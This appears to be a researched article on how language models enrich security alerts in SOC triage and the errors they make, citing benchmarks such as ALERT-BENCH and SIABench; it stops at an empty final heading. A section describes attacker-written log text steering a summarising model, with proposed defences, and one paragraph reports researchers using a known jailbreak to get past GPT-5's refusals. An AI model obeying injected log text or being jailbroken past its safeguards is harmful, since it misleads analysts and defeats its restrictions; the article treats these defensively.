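# Verifying AI-generated alert enrichment before escalation in a security operations centre

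## What does AI enrichment add to a security alert?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems, investigates alerts and starts the response to attacks. An alert is a notice from a detection tool that some recorded activity matched a suspicious pattern. It contains little more than the name of a rule, a machine, a time and perhaps a user account. Before anyone can judge it, a person or a program has to add context, known as enrichment, such as who owns the machine and what else happened on it that morning. Scripts and analysts used to supply all of this context, but language models now supply some of it. The models also summarise what they find and recommend what to do, so the analyst has to decide how much of their output to check before acting.

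### The path of an alert

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on laptops and servers records which programs start and what they connect to. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects logs from many sources and lets analysts search them. Both compare the data they collect with detection rules and produce an alert when they find a match. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of practitioners said endpoint alerts prompt their SOC to act, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users.

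Triage, the first examination of the alert, comes next. The analyst either escalates the alert to a more senior analyst or an incident response team as a possible incident, or closes it because the activity looks benign. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes four tiers of staff. Tier 1 analysts, often junior, do the triage. Tier 2 investigates the cases that tier 1 escalates. Tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for attackers whom no rule has caught, and tier 4 manages the centre.

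Very few of the alerts that Tier 1 handles come from attacks. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) puts an enterprise's load at more than 3,000 alerts a day. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, traced back to a real attack. At that rate, an analyst or program that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts escalates about a hundred of them for every real attack in the queue.

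Many harmless alerts are what *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls benign triggers, where the rule worked as its author intended but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. An administrator who opens a remote-control tool at midnight sets off the same rule as an intruder who does so, and the two alerts may look identical. Only local context distinguishes them, which is why enrichment is so important in triage.

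### Fixed lookups

Most enrichment draws on a short list of fields.

| Field | Usual source | Use in triage |
|---|---|---|
| Asset owner and importance | Inventory of machines | An attack on a payment server matters more than one on a test machine |
| User role | Staff directory | Activity that suits an administrator may look odd for a sales clerk |
| Address and file reputation | Threat intelligence services, which share addresses and files from earlier attacks | A match links the activity to earlier reports |
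| Process history | EDR records | The chain of programs, each starting the next, leads back to the origin |
| Related alerts | SIEM | Other alerts on the same machine, user or address may belong to one attack |
| Vulnerability data | Results of security scans | An exploit does little on a machine without the flaw it needs |
| Attack technique | MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use | A shared label lets analysts compare the case with others |

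A fixed lookup fills such a field by copying from a database. For example, a script takes the machine's name from the alert, finds it in the inventory and pastes the owner's name into the case. The same query against the same database always gives the same answer. Wrong answers normally come from errors in the database, such as an inventory that nobody updated after a laptop changed hands, or from the script matching names incorrectly.

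AI enrichment begins where a language model selects, joins or summarises the context. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a small prototype that enriched six synthetic alerts with the importance of the affected machine and with threat intelligence. One version then applied fixed rules to those values. The other gave them to a language model, which returned a decision to escalate or close, with reasons. Six alerts are far too few to rank the two versions, but the design shows that a single product can contain both kinds of enrichment, the copied values and a language model's interpretation of them.

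### How a language model produces enrichment

Newer tools also let the model choose the context. In one invented alert, Microsoft Word on an accounts department laptop has started PowerShell, a command-line tool built into Windows, and PowerShell has connected to an unfamiliar internet address. Word seldom needs to start PowerShell, and attackers often hide PowerShell commands in documents. A typical tool would handle this alert as follows.

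1. The software passes the alert record to the model: rule, machine, account, time, programs involved.
2. The model chooses searches. In the test environment that Tsegai and colleagues built, a model could fetch other alerts by rule, machine and time, search for an address or user name, count alerts over a period, and look for spikes and rare combinations. A separate operation, a plain fixed lookup, matched identifiers to machines in the host inventory.
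3. The SIEM runs each query and returns records, an error message or nothing. A query that ran correctly and returned no records is an empty search. Some tools let the model search again in light of the results; others stop after one round.
4. The model joins the records to people and machines. It matches the address to the laptop, the laptop to an account and the account to an accounts clerk.
5. It writes a summary in ordinary prose.
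6. It gives a verdict (malicious or benign), a recommendation to escalate or close, and often a confidence.

Through the third step, every value in the case comes from a log or a database, though the model has already shaped the case by choosing where to search. Readers can't tell from the prose which searches it never ran. In the fourth step, a copied fact can become an inference. Suppose the inventory lists the clerk as the laptop's owner and the EDR log records Word opening a file under her account. "The clerk opened the document" is a reasonable inference and usually a correct one, but it goes further than either record, because someone else may have had her password or been sitting at her desk.

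A single field of the table can also hold either copied information or the model's own judgement. For example, software can copy an ATT&CK technique label that the detection rule's author attached to the rule, or the model can infer the same label from the records.

The confidence score needs similar care. In AIDA, a triage system that Tsegai and colleagues designed, the model that proposes a verdict also rates, from 0 to 1, how strongly the evidence supports it. Because this is a self-assessment, a score of 0.9 would mean "right nine times in ten" only if somebody had compared many such scores with the outcomes and found that they matched.

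### Four kinds of claim

A claim is one checkable statement in the enrichment, and its source record is the original entry in a log, inventory or intelligence database that the claim is based on. Sorting claims by what would make them true is helpful.

Observed facts are based on the organisation's own records of events. For example, an analyst can check the statement "Word started PowerShell at 14:02" against process records in the EDR.

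Looked-up facts, such as "the laptop belongs to an accounts clerk" or "a threat intelligence service lists the address as malicious", come from entries that somebody made earlier. Even if the tool copied an entry perfectly, the entry may be out of date. A reputation listing is also another party's opinion, and its quality depends on how that party formed it.

An inference goes beyond any single record. "The document carried malware" is clearly an inference. "The attack has not spread to other machines" is harder to recognise as one because it sounds like an observation, but it may be based on a single search that found nothing in whatever machines and hours the model happened to choose.

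Recommendations, such as "escalate and disconnect the laptop", have no source record to check, so an analyst can only weigh them against the enrichment's other claims, the organisation's rules and the consequences of being wrong.

AI enrichment presents observed facts, database lookups, inferences and recommendations in the same tone, often within one sentence. For example, a model might write, "The clerk's laptop ran a malicious macro that contacted a known attack server, so this should go to tier 2." The connection is an observed fact, while the laptop's owner and the server's reputation came from databases. The claims that there was a macro (a small program inside a document) and that it was malicious are inferences, and the last clause is a recommendation. Each part can fail in its own way, such as by invention, misattribution or omission, while the rest of the sentence stays true.

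### What a wrong decision costs

A wrong escalation wastes time. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that an investigation takes about 75 minutes on average, based on a survey of 250 professionals commissioned by Prophet Security, which sells AI tools for SOCs. If each of the hundred false escalations in the earlier arithmetic took that long, analysts would spend 125 hours on them for every real attack. Ndichu and colleagues also describe how analysts who face a steady stream of false alarms begin to skim by severity score or silence whole classes of alert, which creates blind spots that attackers can exploit.

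When an analyst or a tool wrongly judges an attack benign, the attack is missed and can lead to a breach. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may receive no further review. In Prophet Security's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody had investigated later became a material security incident. This is only a rough guide to the risk of wrong closures, because the figure covers uninvestigated alerts, not misjudged ones, and Prophet Security profits from concern about missed alerts. The outcome is similar, though, since the attacker can continue undetected in both cases.

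A tier 2 analyst who receives a false alarm will normally discover the mistake, but nobody reviews an alert after it is wrongly closed. Attacks tend to set off more than one alert, which gives some protection. For example, the 1,247 alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used for testing included 225 from a single four-day attack campaign. One missed alert therefore doesn't necessarily mean a missed intrusion, unless the tool misjudges the others for the same reason.

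### How widely SOCs use it in 2026

Published adoption figures range from 1% to 79%, largely because they measure different things. The 79% comes from Crowley's survey of 444 practitioners for SANS, a security training organisation, and covers any use of AI or machine learning, which can include statistical filters with no language model. In the same survey, 36% have made the tools part of a defined SOC workflow and 43% use them without one. Vendor products without any customisation are the most common choice, at 38%.

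The low figure concerns AI SOC agents, products that investigate alerts largely by themselves. Gartner, a market research firm, put their adoption at 1 to 5% in 2025. Anton Chuvakin of Google Cloud and Oliver Rochford of the company Aunoo AI had similar findings, according to Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven’t reached*. They drew on more than 30 vendor briefings, practitioners' posts on Reddit and Discord, and interviews with security chiefs and engineers who run the products. Their sample was not random, and Google Cloud sells its own security software. But their account describes how SOCs use the tools, while most surveys cover only whether SOCs have them.

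On this account, SOCs use AI mostly for enrichment. Teams that have adopted it use it to enrich alerts, summarise investigations, draft reports and carry out steps that require no judgement. Chuvakin and Rochford describe a common pattern they call "pilot purgatory", in which a trial turns into a small deployment, human analysts keep making the decisions, and the tool never moves on to more important work. Rochford adds that analysts may see AI summaries on every alert without trusting them.

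Buyers evidently regard enrichment as the safe place to start, which is fair for fixed lookups. But a model's summary already contains inferences, so an analyst who formally makes the decision may be relying on the model's interpretation of records she hasn't opened.

Vendor surveys report much faster growth. In Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), published in May, 36% of 100 security leaders had AI agents in production. In the company's next survey, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*, 74% of 534 respondents had deployed them. The surveys used different samples and wording ("running in production" against "deployed"), so use may not have doubled within months. In the later survey, humans still carry out the agents' proposed actions or approve them first in 47% of teams, while 23% let agents act within set boundaries and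 30% allow them high or full autonomy.

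## What kinds of errors does AI enrichment contain?

Each step in producing AI enrichment, from choosing searches to writing the summary, has its own typical errors. Some errors add a false statement to the case, which an analyst can find by comparing it with its source record. Others leave something out, so the analyst has no statement to compare. The example of the accounts department laptop on which Word started PowerShell can illustrate most of these errors.

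### Invented facts

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. When it copies from a record in its input, the likely words are usually also true. If the record lacks a detail, the model can still produce a plausible one. This is a hallucination, a statement that no source record supports.

Report templates encourage models to invent values. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, argue that a model with ten standard fields to fill and evidence for six will fill all ten, and that the four invented values will read just like the six real ones. They give this as a reason for their design but did not measure it. On the accounts laptop, the EDR record might include the time PowerShell started and the address it contacted, but no hash of the document (a string computed from a file's contents that identifies the file). If the case template has a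 line for the hash, the model may supply a string of the right length, which nobody could tell from a genuine hash by eye.

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant for the SOC of a large university and studied 108 tickets, or alert cases, that experienced analysts worked on with its help between late April and the end of July 2026. One ticket concerned the kind of web address that Cloudflare's tunnel service issues to let people reach a machine inside a private network from the internet. These addresses follow a pattern of four common words joined by hyphens. The assistant named a specific address of this form as suspicious, but that address appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. An analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

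The invention looked right because it followed a pattern in the alert. Two other failures in the same study were much easier to see because the tool calls failed outright. In one, the assistant gave a numeric address to a lookup tool that accepts only domain names, and in the other it called a tool by a name that didn't exist. One invention in 108 tickets doesn't show how often this happens, because the analysts chose which tickets to bring to the assistant and nobody independently assessed the accuracy of its drafts.

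Models also make up facts when they answer from memory. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) gave three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2) the name and description of a known attack group and asked for facts about it, including its country and the software flaws it had exploited. Publicly known flaws are identified by CVE numbers in a shared catalogue. Only 21% of the CVE numbers the best model gave were correct, and it found only 17% of those it should have given. The models named the correct country 70% to 78% of the time. Newer models may be more accurate, but a CVE number recalled by a model still looks the same on the screen as one from last night's scan of the laptop.

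### What retrieval changes

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the logs or a document store and adds the results to the model's input with the question. The model can then copy a fact instead of recalling it.

Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, tested eight models. They instructed each model to give specific evidence or state that the data did not contain the answer, and to list the files that supported its answer. In one test, the models reconstructed a staged attack on a Windows network from its logs. Every step they reported had happened, but the reports covered between 46% and 96% of the 26 steps on the researchers' list, depending on the model.

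Conditions in that test favoured the models. The researchers had developed their log queries against known examples of these attacks, and the logs covered 16 minutes packed with attack activity. On an ordinary day, the logs would contain far more harmless activity that a model could mistake for an attack.

Manivannan and Alharthi got a similar result with a tool that investigates break-ins to cloud storage. The tool builds the prompt for its final report only from fields it has fetched. Across ten staged scenarios, they could trace every statement in its reports to a record, and the tool completely reconstructed nine of the ten. They note that they scored the reports themselves and had no other system for comparison.

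Retrieval reduces invention because it makes the correct values available to the model. The model can still misattribute a statement, because retrieval doesn't check that the cited record supports it. The enrichment can also omit important records, either because the search didn't return them or because the model didn't mention them.

### Misattribution

In misattribution, the record exists but does not support the claim. Banstola and colleagues describe a ticket about a Windows machine that had contacted a public website where visitors can look up their own internet address. The site is harmless, but password-stealing malware also uses such sites, and a detection rule had matched the traffic. As background, the alert linked to a page about one such program on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many malware scanners. The assistant looked up the hash from that link and wrote about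 the malware as though it were on the machine, although it also noted in the same draft that no matching process had run there.

An analyst who followed the link would have found a real page about real malware, but nothing connected that malware to this machine. That missing connection is easy to overlook when the link works.

Mezzi and colleagues measured a related problem in threat intelligence reports, in which security companies and independent writers describe attacks. They had three models read 350 full reports, averaging about 3,000 words, and extract the group responsible, the start of the campaign, the CVE numbers of the exploited flaws, and the attack method. A manually curated dataset supplied the correct answers. In the table, precision is the share of a model's answers that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the model found. The ranges cover the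 three models.

| Item to extract | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attack group | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 |
| CVE numbers | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Attack method | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 |

About three in ten CVE numbers were wrong even though the model had the report in its input. Mezzi and colleagues attribute such errors to the way people write these reports. An account of one campaign also mentions other groups that used the same method, and other methods the same group used elsewhere, and the models confused these asides with the answer. If that explanation is right, many of the wrong CVE numbers were real numbers from the same report, and an analyst would find them by searching it.

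AI tools seem to make more errors on longer texts. Earlier studies cited by Mezzi and colleagues reported precision of 0.83 to 0.89 on passages of only 18 to 106 words. The comparable figure for full reports was 0.76. A good result on one paragraph is therefore weak evidence of how a tool will handle a whole report. Some of the errors are debatable, though. One report describes the attack method as unknown in one passage and as a phishing link in another, which could also confuse a human reader.

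Showing the models worked examples helped with some items and hurt with others. GPT-4o's precision on CVE numbers rose from 0.67 to 0.74, while Gemini's and Mistral's scores for naming the group fell from 0.89 to 0.82. Further training on labelled reports had equally uneven effects.

### Wrong technique and vulnerability numbers

Misattribution is particularly hard to spot when the error is in a code. MITRE ATT&CK gives each attack technique a number, and the numbers of related techniques differ by only a digit or two. PowerShell is T1059.001, and the Windows command shell is T1059.003. If a model labels the PowerShell alert on the accounts laptop T1059.003, the label identifies the wrong program but has the right format and belongs to the right family. Analysts who later search for similar PowerShell cases will miss this one.

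A wrong CVE number can do more harm. Mezzi and colleagues warn that a security team may repair the wrong flaw while the one attackers are exploiting stays open. They also worry that the same question may produce different CVE numbers on different days. To test this, they put each question to each model ten times, with settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible. The extraction scores hardly varied, with confidence intervals at most about 0.02 wide. This variation is small compared with the error rate of three in ten, which suggests that asking again would expose few of the mistakes.

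The model's confidence was also a poor guide to whether its answers were correct. Mezzi and colleagues compared the probability GPT-4o assigned to its answers with the share that were correct. For CVE numbers, the two differed by 28 percentage points on average.

### Wrong joins

Logs rarely identify people. They contain network addresses, account names and device names, which an analyst or a tool has to connect. In the university SOC, analysts typically started with an outside address and looked for the internal address that had contacted it. They then found the device in the records of the DHCP service, which temporarily assigns network addresses to devices, and looked up its owner in a device register.

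Joining records in this way is extremely useful when done well. In one of the malware cases that Cadet and colleagues used, the intrusion alerts identified a suspicious internal address but not its user. Login records linked the address to a user account and a workstation, and web records showed the same address downloading a PowerShell file. A model combined the three sources to identify the user, the workstation and the download. Its conclusion relied on the assumption that one machine had held the address throughout.

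AI enrichment can identify the wrong device if an address has been reassigned since the activity that triggered the alert. Suppose the accounts laptop holds an address at 14:02 and a visitor's tablet holds it at 16:00. If the model investigates at 16:00 and looks up the current holder, it will attribute the laptop's activity to the tablet.

A time-zone error has the same effect. EDR software might record in UTC that PowerShell started at 14:02, while the DHCP service logs in British Summer Time, which is an hour ahead. A model that searches the DHCP log for 14:02 instead of 15:02 may find the previous holder of the IP address.

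Accounts cause similar errors. If four technicians share a "helpdesk" login and the directory lists one of them as its owner, the model may name that person for something a colleague did. It may also confuse users with computers, because Windows computers have their own accounts. In one of Cadet and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-4 gave the computer's account when asked for the user's. Adding a few words to the question to rule out machine accounts solved this.

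Manivannan and Alharthi describe a further problem in cloud services, where people and programs often work under temporary credentials, so one intruder can appear in the logs as several. A tool that groups events by credential splits the attack into unrelated pieces. If the tool groups by network address instead, it may combine the activity of unrelated users who share a connection.

A wrong join is convincing because every record behind it is genuine. The summary contains only the result, such as "Priya's laptop contacted the server". An analyst who checks the log will find the connection to the server, but the name in the summary is wrong.

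### Old and weak threat intelligence

Attackers rent servers and later abandon them, and then somebody else rents the same address, so a reputation listing can easily outlast the activity that justified it. For example, the address that the accounts laptop contacted might have hosted malware 14 months ago and now host a small company's website. A threat intelligence entry normally has a date, but a model that shortens the entry to "a known malware server" omits the date and presents an old report as current. The statement seems well sourced because the listing exists.

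AI enrichment can also make weak intelligence look stronger than it is. One unconfirmed report about an address can spread to several services that copy from one another, and a model may then write that "multiple sources" list the address.

A clean reputation result can be weak evidence too. In four of the university tickets, the firewall had already dropped incoming traffic that matched patterns of attackers' communications. The traffic came from address ranges of large cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, and no reputation service had flagged the addresses. The assistant judged the traffic malicious, while the analysts closed the tickets as benign. Banstola and colleagues regard these as judgement calls. Anyone can rent a cloud address, so an attacker may now be using one that has no bad reports.

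AI enrichment can also treat a reputable provider's legitimate infrastructure as suspicious. When Cadet and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to find the servers from which attackers were controlling an infected machine, its list of candidates included ordinary Microsoft infrastructure. Given the same task, DeepSeek V3 listed only the confirmed server and explained why the evidence against the others was too weak.

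### Omission

A summary can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. For the accounts laptop, a model might correctly report that PowerShell connected to an unfamiliar address for two seconds and that no reputation service had flagged the address. Suppose the EDR log also shows that PowerShell created a scheduled task a minute later to start a program every time the laptop boots. Attackers use such tasks to keep their access, but if the summary leaves this one out, the alert looks like something to close.

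AI enrichment can omit facts because the evidence never reached the model. Cadet and colleagues traced missing answers in 17 malware scenarios, where the models found on average between 64% and 94% of the facts in the reference answers. The queries returned only the top ten values for a field, which in one scenario left out the eleventh of the attackers' servers. In another, a limit on prompt length cut out evidence, and raising it from 20,000 to 60,000 characters increased the share of facts found from 27% to 98%. These losses affect all models alike, so switching to a better model doesn't fix them.

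Enrichment can also lose details when the source material is long. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) describes an incident analysis system that splits text above a set length into segments. The model summarises the first segment and carries that summary into the next. The designers want to protect the model from irrelevant detail, but if an early summary omits the scheduled task, the task is lost unless a later segment mentions it again.

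Supplying raw logs without any selection was worse. Cadet and colleagues tried this with six models on one scenario of 3,694 log entries. Only the first 22 to 158 entries fitted into the models' input, and these recorded mostly ordinary start-up activity. The two best models fell from 100% of the facts to 50%, and the others fell to 38%. All six correctly described the infected machine but missed the most important part, the attackers' servers, which appeared only later in the log.

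The model itself causes other omissions. In the malware scenarios, 42 of the 129 questions had answers spread over at least two pieces of retrieved material. Claude Sonnet 4 found 89% of the facts for these questions, while the four GPT models found 47% to 53%. The GPT models also missed evidence in the staged attack on the Windows network, reporting between two and five of the 11 steps the attackers took in the first five minutes. They relied on the labels of intrusion alerts and gave too little weight to less obvious evidence, such as certificate requests and logins. Enrichment from such a model tends to repeat what the detection tools have already flagged, when an analyst would want the less obvious evidence.

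Summaries of real incidents have similar gaps. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, studied summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. According to Banstola and colleagues' account of the study, summaries the model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Summaries that analysts and the model wrote together took less effort and were more readable and consistent. This evidence comes from incident response, which follows triage, but the model's task of condensing a long record into a few paragraphs is much the same.

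Omissions from a summary are hard to see because analysts who use one to avoid reading a large amount of data are unlikely to check that data for what was left out. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC practitioners' views, quotes one participant who praised an AI search assistant because people "aren't designed to search and analyze 10,000 pieces of information".

### Empty searches reported as reassurance

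A search may return nothing because nothing happened, or because the query covered the wrong hour or log, the SIEM had already deleted the records, or the machine never sent any. In any of these cases, a model may write "no sign of activity on other machines", which is persuasive because careful investigators use the same words after a thorough search.

One of the university's analysts caught such a case when the assistant searched for records from Microsoft Defender, a security product, and found none. The analyst told the assistant that its search had come back empty because it covered only one type of security log. On 12 of the 108 tickets, the assistant's tools failed to find the device, the user or the content of the traffic, and the analyst found the missing information by hand.

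Models differ in how they handle thin evidence. When Cadet and colleagues supplied only one piece of retrieved material per question, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to answer that it had found nothing, while the GPT models took an answer from whatever piece they had. An answer guessed from thin evidence may be wrong. The phrase suggested in the researchers' prompt, "not found in provided data", is accurate, but if a later summary shortens it to "not found", readers will take it as a fact about the network.

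### Missing local knowledge

Some alerts can be judged correctly only with facts that no security tool records. If the IT department plans to update the accounts software on Tuesday night, a burst of PowerShell activity at that time is expected. But the plan may exist only in a calendar or an email that the model can't search. The model then describes the activity accurately and recommends escalation, and its reasoning looks sound to anyone who hasn't heard about the update.

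The university SOC had many alerts of this kind. The assistant marked 15 tickets about Cloudflare tunnels as uncertain, and the analysts closed them all as benign because they knew that students run their own devices on the network and that it is not unusual for a student to set up a tunnel. Banstola and colleagues attribute the assistant's uncertainty to missing background knowledge, not a failure of reasoning. That seems fair, since the assistant was right to be unsure given the information it had.

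A more dangerous error is to fill the gap with a guess. "This is consistent with routine maintenance" sounds like local knowledge, but a model can write it without having seen a maintenance plan. Most alerts are harmless, so the guess will usually be correct. Analysts may get used to accepting it, and may then accept the same explanation for an attacker's activity at night.

Local knowledge can be too broad. One analyst told the assistant that everything ending in the university's domain was not malicious. That rule would clear many false alarms, but it would also clear a university machine that an intruder had taken over.

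### Text that an attacker can write

Some log fields contain text that an outsider chose. Anyone who tries to log in can type any username, and anyone who requests a web page chooses the address. Logging software copies this text exactly, as it should, because investigators need to know what arrived. Manivannan and Alharthi give other examples from cloud logs, such as the names of stored files and the text a browser sends to identify itself.

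A language model that summarises the log reads this text alongside its instructions and the other evidence, and the text can influence the summary. An attempted username shows only that somebody entered those characters, but Manivannan and Alharthi warn that the summary may adopt the attacker's version of events or include false indicators of attack. The model may also run searches outside the investigation. Analysts could easily believe the result because it comes from the SOC's own tool and the statements around it may be accurate.

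To defend against outsiders who try to influence the model through log text, Manivannan and Alharthi recommend that software separate the fields the cloud provider generates from those an outsider supplies, limit the length of the outsider's text, and mark it clearly as data before the model reads it. Their own prototype does only part of this, by grouping events using the provider's fields alone, and they consider the rest essential before anyone uses such a tool in production. They did not test such attempts in their scenarios, so they have no figure for how often one would succeed. None of the six earlier systems in their comparison treated log text as untrusted.

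## How often is the AI wrong?

An invented hash or a wrong owner does most harm when it changes the decision on an alert. Researchers can count the wrong decisions if they know in advance which alerts came from attacks. They need to measure both the share of attack alerts the tool judges harmless and the share of harmless alerts it escalates. Both rates depend heavily on the data and on how the tool organises the model's work, so no single error rate applies to AI triage in general.

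### Triage with a live SIEM

The task in ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026, is similar to the work of a tier 1 analyst. They generated alerts by replaying four days of logs from a public dataset of multi-stage attacks, in time order, through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. They then drew a fixed sample of 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were benign.

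The tool under test received one alert at a time with no other context, chose its own searches in the SIEM, and then escalated or dismissed the alert. The correct answers stayed hidden until scoring. Every version of the tool used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the same search functions, so the versions differed only in how they organised the model's work. The counts in the table were calculated from the published rates.

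| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts missed (of 225) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a decision | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then reviews and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each guided by the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
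| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, did best but still dismissed two in five attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed the most attacks, partly because the model changed more right answers than wrong ones when it reviewed its own decisions.

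All five approaches escalated too few alerts to catch every attack. Attacks made up 18% of the sample, but the approaches escalated only 8.5% to 14% of the alerts. Direct-Prompt escalated just one benign alert out of 1,022, so an analyst who saw only its escalations would think it was very accurate.

The model could have caught most of the attacks it missed. Only 26 of the 225 attack alerts were missed by all five approaches, and at least one approach escalated each of the other 199. Some of those escalations may have been partly luck, since Self-Refine also escalated 65 benign alerts. But all five approaches had the same tools and logs, so much of the difference between them must come from which searches the model ran and how it interpreted the results.

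### When the searches return nothing

Tsegai and colleagues then examined the records of all 6,235 investigations to see what preceded a miss. The clearest pattern was that misses often followed searches that returned nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. The other three approaches all dismissed at least 88% when they had found nothing.

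These rates also explain why ReAct missed 25 more attacks than Direct-Prompt despite searching more. Converted into counts, they show that each approach dismissed 47 attack alerts after finding at least one record. After finding none, ReAct dismissed 69 and Direct-Prompt dismissed 44, which accounts for the whole difference.

A reasonable search can miss related activity, as happens with some scans of web servers. The attacker's software requests hundreds of guessed page addresses, most of them only once. If the model searches for the exact page named in the alert, it finds no other activity, whereas a search for the computer that sent the request would find the whole scan. AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues' own triage system, missed an attack in a second scenario this way. It searched for a page address that occurred once and found only the original alert.

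Each further empty search made ReAct more likely to dismiss an alert. It escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, and 11.9% after two empty results. The model seems to have treated each empty result as further evidence that nothing was there.

This association may not be causal. Tsegai and colleagues did not withhold results from some investigations to see what would change, and attacks that leave few traces are probably harder to judge in any case. Across the five approaches, investigations that retrieved nothing led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 dismissals of attack alerts. Attacks made up 18% of these dismissals, the same share as in the whole sample, so dismissing an alert after finding nothing was no more reliable than dismissing one picked at random.

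Four of the five approaches retrieved fewer records on average before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

### How far the ALERT-BENCH results apply

The 40% figure comes from one attack on one network. Tsegai and colleagues chose this scenario from the eight in the dataset because it had the fewest alerts, which made repeated testing practical. Two rules that flag rejected web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. A two-line script that escalated every alert from those rules and closed the rest would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, far better than GPT-4.1 did.

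Only someone who already knew the answers could have written that script, and in an ordinary SOC broken links and badly written software set off the same rules. But the script's success shows how narrow the test is. The test mostly measures whether a model recognises web scanning against a background of email logins and routine network notices. Only two attack alerts involved an intruder gaining higher privileges, and Tsegai and colleagues rightly draw no conclusions from so few.

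Some of the misses may also have been minor. Attackers scan servers early on to look for a way in, and public web servers receive scans all the time. Some SOCs would close an alert about a scan that found nothing, but ALERT-BENCH counts closing it as a missed attack because the request was part of the staged campaign. The same 40% would be much more alarming for alerts about stolen passwords or malware.

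GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models are considerably stronger. But how a tool uses its model matters at least as much. AIDA, also using GPT-4.1, missed only 3.1% of the same attack alerts. A buyer therefore can't infer much about a product's error rate from the model it uses.

### Tests that supply the evidence

SIABench, the benchmark in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (March 2026), removes most of the work of finding evidence. Its main part has 25 incidents from training platforms for security analysts. The model receives the files for each incident, such as a recording of network traffic or a copy of a computer's memory, and uses forensic tools to answer about nine questions on what happened, for a total of 229 questions.

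In an average incident, GPT-5 answered 80.7% of the questions correctly, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 81.7%, and the older GPT-4o 57.9%. Reconnaissance, the attacker's early scanning and probing, was one of the easier areas, and GPT-4o answered 11 of 12 questions on it correctly. GPT-4o is older than the same company's model in ALERT-BENCH, but it did well on this kind of activity once it had the right file. This fits the idea that many of the ALERT-BENCH misses began with poor searches.

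The comparison can't settle the matter, because too much else differs. A typical SIABench question tells the model what to look for, such as whether the traffic contains evidence of port scanning (trying a machine's network ports one after another) and, if so, which address was responsible. All 25 SIABench incidents are real attacks, so a model isn't penalised for treating everything as suspicious, whereas more than four in five ALERT-BENCH alerts were benign. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 also belong to different generations, and the two studies don't include results for both models on both benchmarks.

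Solutions to the 25 incidents are available online, so models may have seen some during training. To reduce this risk, the researchers reworded the scenarios and renamed the files. As a check, they also tested GPT-5 on exercises published after its training data ended. It answered 17 of 20 questions correctly, in line with its main score, although most of these exercises were easy. GPT-5 at first refused some tasks as policy violations. The researchers completed the test using a known jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions, which a SOC could hardly rely on in daily work.

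A model can score 80% per question and still make at least one error in most incidents. GPT-5 answered every question correctly in only 5 of the 25 incidents, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 8. Many of the errors were linked. For example, when a model failed to extract a malicious document from the traffic, it also failed every later question about that document. Errors in enrichment carry forward in the same way, since starting with the wrong machine or account affects every statement that follows.

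The newer models also failed less visibly. GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of all questions and answered 19.2% incorrectly. GPT-5 gave up on only 0.4%, ran out of permitted steps on 3.9%, and answered 14.9% incorrectly. Total failures fell by more than half, mostly because GPT-5 gave up less often. Wrong answers fell by less than a quarter, and they made up over three quarters of GPT-5's failures, compared with about two fifths of GPT-4o's. An analyst who sees that a tool has given up can take over the search, but a wrong answer doesn't show her that she needs to.

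Two other benchmarks, ExCyTIn-Bench and CyberSOCEval, often appear in discussions of AI in the SOC. Tsegai and colleagues describe ExCyTIn-Bench as a test in which a model answers questions about an attack by querying tables of security logs, often following several linked records. They describe CyberSOCEval as covering malware analysis and reasoning about threat intelligence. Neither tests the decision to escalate or close an alert, so a high score on either would show useful skill but could not be converted into a rate of missed attacks.

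### A simulated company with a newer model

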